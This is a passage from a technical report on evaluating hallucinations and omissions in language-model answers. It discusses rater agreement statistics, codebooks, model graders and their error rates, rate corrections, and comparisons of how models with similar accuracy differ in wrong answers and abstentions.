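- Kappa: E = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa = (0.97 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608) = 0.23
- AC1: E = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, so AC1 = (0.97 − 0.0392)/(1 − 0.0392) = 0.97

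The last two rows give *agreement by label*. For flagged answers, this is twice the number of answers both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags. In the first set, it is 2 × 1/(4 + 4) = 25%, so when one rater flagged an answer, the other agreed only one time in four. The formula is the same as F1 with one rater as the reference.

On its own, the AC1 of 0.97 would make the hallucination labels look excellent, while the kappa of 0.23 would suggest a problem without showing whether the raters disagreed often or merely had few hallucinations to find. Comparing the raters' hallucination rates doesn't help either, because both would report 2%. If a third person settled the six disputed answers, the final count could be anything from 1 to 7, a rate between 0.5% and 3.5%.

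Neither coefficient is enough, so evaluators should report agreement for each label, along with the counts. The counts matter because one answer can greatly change a percentage based on so few flags. If both raters had flagged one of the six disputed answers, agreement on flagged answers would have been 44% instead of 25%.

### Raters with something to check against

Agreement is high when raters can compare each answer with a verified answer or a definite source. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement for HalluScore, Alansari and Luqman's Arabic recall test. Two annotators checked answers from 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence, and kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the models. Alansari and Luqman had kept questions that consistently trigger hallucinations, so the raters probably used both labels often.

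Those annotators also had to apply the test's exemption for hedged errors. The high kappa suggests that people can apply a written rule for this consistently, although it doesn't show how many hedged answers the annotators judged.

Raters agree less on finer labels. For the 4,000 answers in HalluTruthQA, the other Arabic dataset that Alansari and colleagues describe, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the narrow type. This is another reason to use a program to separate fabrication from misreference when the records make that possible.

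Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, had physicians compare 1,876 model responses with the medical records of patients who had digestive symptoms. A hallucination was any fabricated information, such as a symptom or test that the record didn't contain. Two independent groups of raters disagreed on only 81 responses (kappa 0.906). Hallucinations appeared in 685 responses, so the high kappa reflects good agreement on errors as well as on clean responses. Two physicians then sorted 928 wrong diagnoses by cause, such as ignoring a key clue or misinterpreting one, and disagreed on 77 (kappa 0.859). The models date from 2024 or earlier, which matters less for studying raters than for ranking models.

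These results fit the kappa of 0.91 that Seifi and Seyfi's specialists reached when looking up medical references in databases. None of the three studies tests record lookup, but raters can also check answers to lookup questions against something definite, so similar agreement seems achievable.

High agreement doesn't make the labels correct. Two raters who follow the same faulty reference answer, such as the one for Yu and colleagues' Sputnik question, will agree on the wrong label.

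### When one label is rare

Two studies show how far a rare label can lower kappa. Both cover other labelling tasks, so they aren't evidence of how well people recognise hallucinations in factual answers.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the reasoning steps of AI agents working on scientific problems. Three experts then checked the labels and judged nearly all of them correct. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of judgments, but the overall kappa was 0.067. The physicians who sorted wrong diagnoses by cause agreed slightly less often, on about 92% of cases, yet their kappa was 0.859. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was much less likely among the physicians because their cases were spread over several causes.

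One pair of experts checked 415 labels assigned by a language model. They agreed on 98.8% of them, but their kappa was −0.006 because they disagreed on five labels and never both marked the same label as wrong. Their judgments are good evidence that the model's labels were mostly right, but no evidence that the experts could identify the same mistakes.

Ríos-García and colleagues also report a *prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa* of 0.853, which they consider more informative. But for a label with two options, this measure is twice the proportion of agreement, minus 1, so it only rescales the 92.6% and adds no information about the rare label.

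Kappa can even be zero when raters mostly agree. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged a language model's classifications and summaries of Reddit posts about harm from AI. In three subsets of 8 to 14 posts, they agreed on between 75% and 87.5% of judgments, and in the smallest subset they disagreed only once. Kappa was still 0.000 in all three, because one annotator had given every item in the subset the same label. When that happens, A and E both equal the share of items to which the other annotator gave that label, so kappa is zero however high that share is.

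If both raters give every item the same label, 1 − E is zero and kappa is undefined. This happened in two experiments in *ragR* (2026), which presents software for building and testing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Both annotators rated every answer fully relevant.

AC1 avoids these breakdowns, but it can be high even when raters disagree about which items belong in a rare category. For *PerHalluEval*, Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to write 4,000 false answers and 4,000 false summaries in Persian. Three annotators checked whether each one contained a hallucination. AC1 was 0.89 for the answers and 0.91 for the summaries, and a majority of the annotators rejected only 171 answers and 83 summaries. The check was meant to find those unsuitable items, and a high AC1 doesn't show whether the annotators agreed on which ones they were.

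### Are omissions harder to agree on?

Raters probably disagree more about omissions when the question is open-ended, because they have to decide what the answer should have contained. If someone asks a model to "describe Calvorin 20 mg", one rater may expect the licence holder and another may not. If someone asks for the approval date and storage limit, both raters know what the answer should include.

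The best direct comparison comes from Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Two clinicians independently labelled sentences from 46 medical documents and their model-written summaries. They judged whether the source supported each summary sentence, whether each source sentence was important, and whether the summary covered it. An omission was an important source sentence that the summary did not cover. The agreement column below shows agreement on flagged sentences.

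| Source | Label | Sentences | Flags by each clinician | Flagged by both | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | Hallucination | 465 | 32 and 28 | 24 | 80% | 0.79 |
| Doctor–patient conversations | Omission | 826 | 27 and 31 | 21 | 72% | 0.71 |
| Hospital stays | Hallucination | 228 | 12 and 6 | 4 | 44% | 0.42 |
| Hospital stays | Omission | 1,808 | 264 and 259 | 222 | 85% | 0.82 |
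| Radiology reports | Hallucination | 79 | 3 and 2 | 2 | 80% | 0.79 |
| Radiology reports | Omission | 120 | 4 and 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.74 |

The clinicians agreed less on omissions than on hallucinations in conversations, but far more on omissions in hospital stays. The radiology numbers are too small to mean much. The low agreement on hallucinations in hospital stays is also based on only 14 different sentences that the clinicians flagged between them.

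Percentage agreement does not show the contrast in the hospital records, because it was 95.6% for both labels. AC1, calculated from the published counts, does not show it either, at 0.95 for hallucinations and 0.94 for omissions. Agreement also depends on the unit being labelled. The clinicians agreed on 95.6% of individual summary sentences, but they agreed for only 10 of the 16 hospital summaries on whether the summary contained any hallucination.

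The results for conversations support part of the explanation for why omissions may be harder. The clinicians' agreement was 91% on which sentences were important and 93% on which ones the summary had failed to cover, but only 72% on omissions, which were sentences that met both conditions. If two clinicians disagree on either judgment, one can count a sentence as an omission when the other doesn't. When a question names the fields the answer should include, raters only have to judge coverage.

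Such disagreements can change an evaluation's result. Bedi and colleagues built a tool that points reviewers to likely omissions. On the conversations, it missed an average of 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

Other comparisons are no more decisive:

- In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), four experts rated the completeness of reports slightly more consistently than their factual accuracy.
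- In *Play Favorites* (2025), people agreed on 67% of ratings for completeness and 90% for logical correctness. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, reversed the order, at 0.47 for completeness and 0.31 for logical correctness.
- Rowe and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether a summary was factual in 92% of cases and on whether it was complete in 93%. Kappa was 0.292 and 0.190, respectively. These figures imply that both annotators called the same summary unfactual only twice and the same summary incomplete only once, which is too little to compare.

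*OmitEHR* (2026) also reports rater agreement, but only for omissions. Two clinicians used a three-level scale to judge how fully a doctor's summary of a hospital stay reflected each of 300 sentences from the patient's notes. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements, was 0.647. There is no matching figure for hallucinations.

The evidence is therefore limited and mixed. It also comes from summaries, reports and other long answers, where completeness is a matter of judgment. In record lookup, omission may well be the easier label to apply, because the question lists the required fields and a rater only has to check whether each one is present.

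### Good rating practice

Raters need a *codebook*, a written set of rules for assigning labels. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) has a short one for judging answers against references. An answer is correct if it contains at least one reference answer, and refusals and nonsense are incorrect. Raters can ignore extra claims unless the claims are so irrational that they make the whole response wrong. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.88 on one set of answers and 0.75 on another.

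That codebook would be a poor choice for the medicines register, even if people applied it consistently. It gives abstentions, processing failures and hallucinations the same label, and an answer with a correct approval date followed by a false licence holder would still count as correct. A codebook for the register should define each label and give examples of borderline answers, including hedged dates, false "not recorded" replies and unrequested claims. It should also state whether an answer can have more than one label.

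In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), three physicians reviewed the same timeline of a patient's illness, written by GPT-4o, and each flagged a different problem. The first objected that it left out a gastric bypass operation, the second noted a problem with the patient's earlier doctor's visits, and the third objected that findings were at the wrong points in the timeline. The first physician labelled the missing operation "Other Unsupported", although a missing fact is not an unsupported claim. Across the study, the overlap between physicians' choices of hallucination type was only 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rating every requested field separately would reduce this disagreement, since all raters would have to consider the same items.

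Raters should not know which model wrote an answer, because they may look harder for errors from a model they distrust. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), neither annotator knew which experimental condition a response came from, yet they agreed on only 68% of labels on a five-level scale (kappa 0.54). Blinding guards against favouritism but doesn't make a difficult scale easier to apply. Raters should also work without seeing each other's labels or any automatic ones, as the clinicians in *OmitEHR* did, so that their agreement doesn't come from copying.

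At least two people should rate each answer in the sample used to measure agreement, and someone else should settle their disputes, a step called *adjudication*. Yang, Li and colleagues had two additional physicians settle disagreements about hallucinations, while for HalluTruthQA, disputed items went to an expert in the subject. An adjudicator who sees a pattern in the disputes can also correct the codebook, and the raters then need to relabel any earlier answers that the new rule affects.

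Evaluators should calculate agreement before adjudication, as Rowe and colleagues did, because once raters reach a consensus their agreement is 100% by definition. They should also publish the counts behind it, as Bedi and colleagues did, so that readers can calculate AC1 or agreement by label.

The remaining difficulty is finding enough errors to rate. If 2% of answers contain hallucinations, a random sample of 200 will have about four. A lookup test can avoid this problem because a program can first set aside the answers that match the reference. For Models A and B, that would leave 80 answers, with 36 hallucinations, 28 omissions and 16 processing failures, so no label would be rare. The raters could label all 80 in random order, mixed with a sample of the matching answers in case some contain false additions.

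## Can a language model do the grading?

People can label the 80 answers from Models A and B that didn't match the reference, but a large benchmark produces too many for that, so most evaluators grade automatically. *Exact matching* accepts a reply only if it matches the reference answer character for character. *Normalised matching* first removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as differences in capitalisation and punctuation. A *model grader* is a language model that judges whether the reply and the reference answer mean the same thing.

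### Dates, units, names and long answers

Exact matching rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones. *PoTRE* (2026) includes cases where it rejected "7/5" because the reference was 1.4, and "Option I" because the reference was "I". The same problem occurs with names, such as the *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) example of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which a model may call "the FBI" or "F.B.I."

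Normalised matching correctly accepts some of these answers, but it also accepts some wrong ones. The number comparison in *SLMJury* (2026) deletes units, currency symbols and percent signs, which does little harm in school maths problems but would be dangerous for storage limits. *RENDER* (2026) and *Not One Belief* (2026) accept a reply that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. The table shows the results of exact and normalised matching on the medicines register. The normalised match combines these rules and also converts dates to one format.

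| Reference answer | Reply | Should pass? | Exact matching | Normalised matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2019 | "It was approved on 2019-06-02." | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| 25 °C | "25 °F" | No | Rejects | Accepts |
| 25 °C | "77 °F" | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| Hale & Orme | "Hale and Orme" | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| Calvorin 20 mg | "Calvorin" | No | Rejects | Accepts |
| 2 June 2019 | "14 March 2016, not 2 June 2019." | No | Rejects | Accepts |

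The last reply mentions the right date only to reject it. *Not One Belief* warns of this weakness with the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which is marked correct when the reference answer is Hopper. Long answers are most at risk, so a language model graded one model's long answers by reading them in full.

A model grader could grade all six replies correctly, but it needs rules to do so. The prompt for financial questions in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) instructs the grader not to assume a missing percent sign, and allows a difference of 0.005 when the question requires two decimal places. The *RENDER* prompt instructs the grader to accept "Jan 2024" for "January 2024" but to reject "John" for "John Smith", although the paper's own containment rule would accept "John".

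Judging by meaning can also be too generous for record lookup. The grader in *PoTRE* accepted "aspergillosis" where the reference was "fungal infection", because aspergillosis is a more specific correct answer. If a patient's record says only "fungal infection", it doesn't support the more specific diagnosis.

The choice of grading method can change which model ranks first. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) gave models 10,000 questions about short passages, about half of them unanswerable. Under normalised matching, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2. A model grader, GPT-6 Luna, then gave full or partial credit to answers that matching had rejected but that resembled a reference answer in meaning. With this credit, Claude scored 92.8 and Gemini 91.7.

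The researchers also had the grader judge rejected answers using only the passage, without the reference answers. It accepted more than 90% of the answers that the two models gave to questions the benchmark labels unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong or the grader is too lenient, and we can't tell which from the grader's verdicts alone.

For lists, *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) matches what it can and sends only the unmatched items to a model grader. This saves money, but the matching has to be strict, because a wrong item that it accepts, such as "25 °F", never reaches the grader.

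### What the grader thinks a hallucination is

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (October 2026), Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues compared model graders with people and found that one line of the prompt could matter more than the choice of grader. They collected 900 answers to recall questions, 300 from each of three small models. One annotator labelled all of them, and a second labelled 300 (kappa 0.808). An answer counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim. True additions were allowed, so if the reference was "Paris", "Paris, the capital of France" was acceptable but "Paris, founded in 1887" was not.

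Seven model graders then labelled the same answers with three prompts. The first defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support. The second used the annotators' definition. The third added more detailed rules to the second and didn't consistently improve on it. In the table, kappa measures each grader's agreement with the main annotator, and the kappa ranges are across the three models that wrote the answers. The error counts are totals from the published results. The main annotator labelled 499 answers clean and 401 hallucinated.

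| Grader | Kappa, first prompt | False alarms / misses | Kappa, second prompt | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 381 / 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 255 / 15 | 0.63–0.77 | 58 / 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 172 / 50 | 0.60–0.69 | 65 / 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 84 / 43 | 0.71–0.76 | 54 / 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 181 / 61 | 0.50–0.62 | 51 / 136 |
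| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 278 / 48 | 0.43–0.61 | 95 / 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 216 / 108 | 0.22–0.47 | 26 / 260 |

With the first prompt, every grader labelled too many answers as hallucinations. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 clean answers. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 still flagged slightly too many answers, but the other six graders flagged too few. Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations.

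GPT-5.4 did roughly what the first prompt asked, since a true detail missing from a one-word reference is unsupported by that reference. It would therefore be unfair to call it a bad grader. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same instruction more loosely, which happened to fit the annotators' definition. When the researchers removed the extra details from answers and graded them again with the first prompt, the false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

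Simpler programs also erred in opposite directions. One that tested whether the reference logically implied the answer raised 468 false alarms and missed six hallucinations. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, raised 63 false alarms and missed 195 hallucinations.

For record lookup, the first definition is closer to the right one, as long as the grader is given the whole record. A grader given only the reference answer would also flag a reply that correctly adds Hale & Orme as the licence holder.

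### How many flags are right, and how many errors get through?

A grader can flag claims wrongly even when it has the source. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages retrieved from four European heart guidelines. The researchers then reviewed all 606 cases in which GPT-4.1-mini had marked a claim as refuted by the guidelines, and a physician confirmed the true hallucinations.

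| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 46.9% |
| Verifier's own error | 235 | 38.8% |
| Claim correct according to another source | 50 | 8.3% |
| Claim from a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

If the supplied guidelines were the only authority, as the records are in a lookup test, the last two groups would also count as hallucinations. Then 61% of the verifier's flags would be correct, which is still poor. The system also rewrote the claims the verifier flagged, which turned some correct claims into mistakes.

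Rechecking the flagged claims with GPT-5.4 helped only partly. Given the same passages, it confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but also 113 of the 235 claims the verifier had wrongly flagged. On a set that also included accepted claims, kappa between GPT-5.4 and the verifier was 0.505.

To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict. Five were wrong, which gives an estimated error rate of 3.2% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. At that rate, about 452 of the 14,274 claims the verifier accepted would be wrong, more than the 284 errors it caught. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 95 to 963 missed errors.

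*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* reports much better results for model graders. OpenAI's o3 checked the reasoning that four models had written about hospital records, and a clinical expert reviewed a random subset of 200. The expert confirmed 97.2% of o3's hallucination flags and 97.8% of its omission flags. Those percentages could come from as few as 36 hallucination flags and 46 omission flags.

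This measure, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of flags that are right. It doesn't measure how many errors the grader missed. With 35 correct hallucination flags out of 36, o3 would have found every hallucination in a sample that contained 35, but only half of them in a sample that contained 70.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common errors are. If a grader catches 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 95% of its flags are right when half the answers are hallucinated. When only 6% are hallucinated, about 53% of its flags are right, because there are many more clean answers to flag by mistake. This may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since the cardiology verifier flagged roughly 4% of claims, while o3 found omissions in 88% of one model's responses. A high confirmation rate on reasoning full of errors is therefore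 weak evidence that a grader will do well on lookup answers, most of which are correct.

### Choosing a different grader

Language models can grade the same answers differently even when they are given identical prompts. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label chatbot answers to mental health questions using the same prompts. Agreement between the models was low, with an average kappa of 0.118. The labels recorded whether an answer advised managing symptoms at home, seeking medical care, or getting tests or seeing a specialist, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on hallucinations or omissions.

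The average kappa is low partly because one label was rare. The graders agreed on more than 96% of answers about tests and specialists, yet kappa was zero for two of the three pairs. But much of the disagreement was real. Llama labelled nearly every answer as advising medical care, and agreed with OLMo on only 16% of those labels. The choice of grader could reverse a finding. One chatbot advised medical care more often when questions lacked detail according to OLMo's labels, but less often according to Qwen's, and both differences were statistically significant.

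Newer graders can appear equally good and still disagree just as sharply. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 2,675 responses that came with a source, a task much closer to record lookup. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider, a cheaper model that picks a label instead of writing text, had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of hallucinated responses a grader catches and the share of clean ones it passes.

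| Grader | Clean responses wrongly flagged | Hallucinated responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 3.2% | 31.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 5.9% |

If 5% of a model's answers were hallucinated and these error rates held, the measured hallucination rate would be about 6% with Perplexity Decider as the grader and about 32% with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol would be the better choice for finding answers for a person to check, but its raw count would be useless as a hallucination rate.

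### Grading one answer ten times

An evaluator can find some of a grader's weak points without human labels. Haas and colleagues did this for *SimpleQA Verified* by grading each reply ten times, as described earlier, and looking for replies whose grades disagreed. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 2.0, a high setting at which borderline cases tend to get different grades on different runs.

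Grades varied for approximate numbers, even though the original prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. One question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and a model answered 180. Grades also varied for refusals that sound like answers. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show never gives an exact number, although the reference answer was seven.

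The most concrete change replaced the rule about significant figures with acceptable ranges written into the numerical reference answers. Counts up to 50 and inherently exact values still had to match exactly, medium-sized quantities got a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. For example, the reference for a question about the number of UN Volunteers became 8,282 with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. On the same 1,073 questions, adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5% to 58.4% without any change to the model.

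With more examples of refusals and the new rules on additions and lists of guesses, the prompt grew by 15%.

This kind of test finds answers that the grader scores inconsistently, but finding answers it misgrades all ten times requires human labels. One example is a false "not recorded" that the prompt itself classes as "not attempted".

### Correcting a measured rate

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs, it is possible to estimate the true hallucination rate from the measured one. *Sensitivity* is the share of hallucinated answers that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean answers that it leaves unflagged. The flags include real hallucinations and false alarms:

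Measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

True rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of answers as hallucinated. The true rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are hallucinated, and the grader catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 clean answers, for a total of 100 flags.

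The sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the sample had 100 hallucinated and 100 clean answers, and the test had 1,000 answers, the interval for the true hallucination rate would be 0% to about 10%. With 1,000 clean answers in the sample, it would narrow to between 3.3% and 8.8%. Labelling more clean answers helps most here because nearly all the test answers are clean, so a small error in the estimated specificity affects many of them.

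The correction can also give impossible results. With the same grader, a measured rate of 4% implies a true rate of −1.2%, because false alarms alone should have produced about 5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a different labelling task, sets such estimates to zero.

A measured error rate of zero can also be misleading, because a grader that can't recognise the kinds of error a model makes will count none, however many there are. No formula can recover the true rate from that count. The grader in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, recognised only about a fifth of error patterns and flagged nothing in the main batch.

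### Why one correction may not fit two models

Human labels are expensive, and one way to need fewer is to measure a grader's error rates on one model's answers and use them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if one model hallucinates far more than another, as long as the grader's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right.

That condition often fails. Even with the better prompt in Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 12% of Llama-3-8B's clean answers and 27% of Mistral-7B's. The table shows the result of measuring GPT-5.4's errors on Llama's answers and using them to correct both models' scores. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

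| Hallucination rate | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 44.7% | 51.0% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.4's labels | 47.0% | 58.7% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4's labels, corrected with Llama's error rates | 44.7% | 59.6% | 14.9 points |

The correction has to work for Llama because the grader's error rates came from the same answers. For Mistral it makes the estimate slightly worse, and the difference between the models grows to more than twice its true size. The formula subtracts the same number from both measured rates and then divides both by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.78. Dividing by 0.78 enlarges any difference between the models, including the part caused by the grader's extra false alarms on Mistral.

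A weaker grader makes this much worse, because the divisor is closer to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from a general knowledge test. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points. With a different grader, the shared correction put Gemma 21.8 points behind. Both corrected estimates had the wrong sign, yet they looked conclusive because their 95% confidence intervals lay entirely below zero.

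Measuring the grader's errors separately for each model removes this bias but not the uncertainty. With Mistral Large, the separately corrected difference could be anything from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and gives the grader's labels less weight when the grader is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

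Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1 on each model's answers, with a confidence interval, before relying on a shared correction. A perfect grader scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0. Mistral Large, used as the grader, scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Similar scores don't guarantee a fair comparison. On mathematics questions, where Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, the difference between the grader's scores could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen.

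## Can two models with the same accuracy fail in different ways?

Models A and B are invented, but two commercial models show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) had four models fill in 22 fields for each of 91 articles about AI and brain imaging, or 2,002 values per model. The fields ranged from the year of publication to the risk that test data had leaked into training. The researchers compared each value with the one that expert reviewers had agreed on.

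Claude Opus 4.5 got 51.3% of the values right and Perplexity's Sonar Pro got 52.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Sonar Pro was three times as likely to write "not reported" when the article contained the information.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,027 | 1,044 |
| Omission ("not reported", but the article had a value) | 26 | 80 |
| Wrong value | 949 | 878 |
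| Omissions as a share of errors | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| Omissions as a share of all values | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The study uses "omission" for what this report calls a false "not recorded". Both models were told to write "not reported" for missing information and not to guess. Sulaimanov and colleagues conclude that Claude tends to give a value even when it is uncertain. That is plausible, but they didn't measure uncertainty. A better test would be how often each model filled in a field that the article left out, but the published counts combine those cases with all other wrong values.

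The study didn't assess hallucination, and the number of wrong values is a poor measure of it because the scoring required an exact match. All four models scored 0% on one field, the main performance result of each article, mostly because they wrote the numbers in a different form. When the researchers compared meanings instead, the models were right in 89.0% to 97.8% of articles, so at least 81 of the 91 answers marked wrong for each model were correct.

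This mismatch can't explain the difference in omissions. Each model found the performance result in at least 89% of articles, so no more than 10 of Sonar Pro's omissions can come from that field. That leaves at least 70 in the other fields, compared with at most 26 for Claude.

Claude did better on simple categories such as the year (92.9% against 88.9%), while Sonar Pro did better on fields that required judgment or information from several parts of an article (12.2% against 8.5%). The simple fields are the closest to record lookup, although the models were reading articles, not records. The study can't show a difference in processing failures, because the researchers retried failed calls and excluded at most one unreadable value per model.

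### Guessing and abstaining

Tests of unaided recall show larger differences, because some models abstain much more than others. The recall test by Cheng and colleagues has 2,104 questions, all of which five open models had failed to answer correctly. GPT-5 got 55.7% right and o3 got 57.0%. The researchers also report *attempted accuracy*, the share of attempted questions that a model got right, which was 64.3% for GPT-5 and 58.2% for o3. The share of wrong answers follows from these two figures:

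Wrong answers = accuracy / attempted accuracy − accuracy

- GPT-5: 55.7/0.643 − 55.7 = 30.9%
- o3: 57.0/0.582 − 57.0 = 40.9%

| | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| Wrong | about 31% | about 41% |
| Not attempted | 13.3% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 59.7 | 57.6 |
| Net score | about 25 | about 16 |

Over the whole test, o3 gave about 210 more wrong answers than GPT-5 and only about 27 more correct ones. The two models may know different facts, so o3's wrong answers aren't necessarily on the questions that GPT-5 declined. These totals therefore don't show whether GPT-5 is good at recognising what it doesn't know.

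A model can even have lower accuracy and a better net score. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1, the recall benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon, set to high reasoning, had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11% (of the questions it didn't get right). If c is the percentage correct, then:

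- Wrong answers = c − 54
- Wrong answers = 0.11 × (100 − c)
- c = 65/1.11 = 58.6, so wrong answers = 4.6

Gemini therefore got about 59% right and 5% wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 37%, compared with 10% for Claude. Claude scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 times the credit for a correct one.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also includes both measures in its general Intelligence Index, weighting accuracy at 10% and not hallucinating at 5%, so someone who looks only at the index would miss this difference. Both companies have since released newer models, which appear in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

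Both of these tests measure recall without records. Cheng and colleagues' search test is somewhat closer to record lookup, since every model can use the same web search tool. In that test, o3 got 74.8% of questions right and Claude 4.5 Opus got 73.2%, but o3 got about 18% wrong and Claude about 10%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how often they answer wrongly, even when they can search for the answer.

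### False claims and missing facts

Two models can also differ in the balance between false claims and missing facts, which is harder to see than abstention. Cheng and colleagues tested this with roughly 1,500 questions about images. A model grader checked whether each answer covered the essential facts and whether it contradicted the reference facts, the image or common knowledge. An answer had to pass both checks to count as accurate.

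The paper gives the share of answers that passed each check and the share that passed both. From these it is possible to calculate how many failed only one check:

| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 41.5% | 41.0% |
| Incomplete, no contradiction | 23.6% | 12.9% |
| Contradiction, but complete | 17.3% | 23.8% |
| Both faults | 17.6% | 22.3% |

GPT-5 mini more often left out essential facts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash more often contradicted something. The grader agreed only moderately with human judgments, with average F1 scores of 72 for completeness and 78 for contradictions, so small differences mean little. But the share of answers that were incomplete without contradicting anything was nearly twice as high for GPT-5 mini as for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

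*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference in omissions, though between models of unequal accuracy. Three older models answered 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 radiology reports. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the report and once with the report plus the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 12,000 answers and could give an answer more than one error label.

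| | Grok | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 94.9% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
| Omissions, questions on diagnostic confidence | 0.2% | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Hallucinations, questions on details of a finding | 6.8% | 7.5% | 12.2% |

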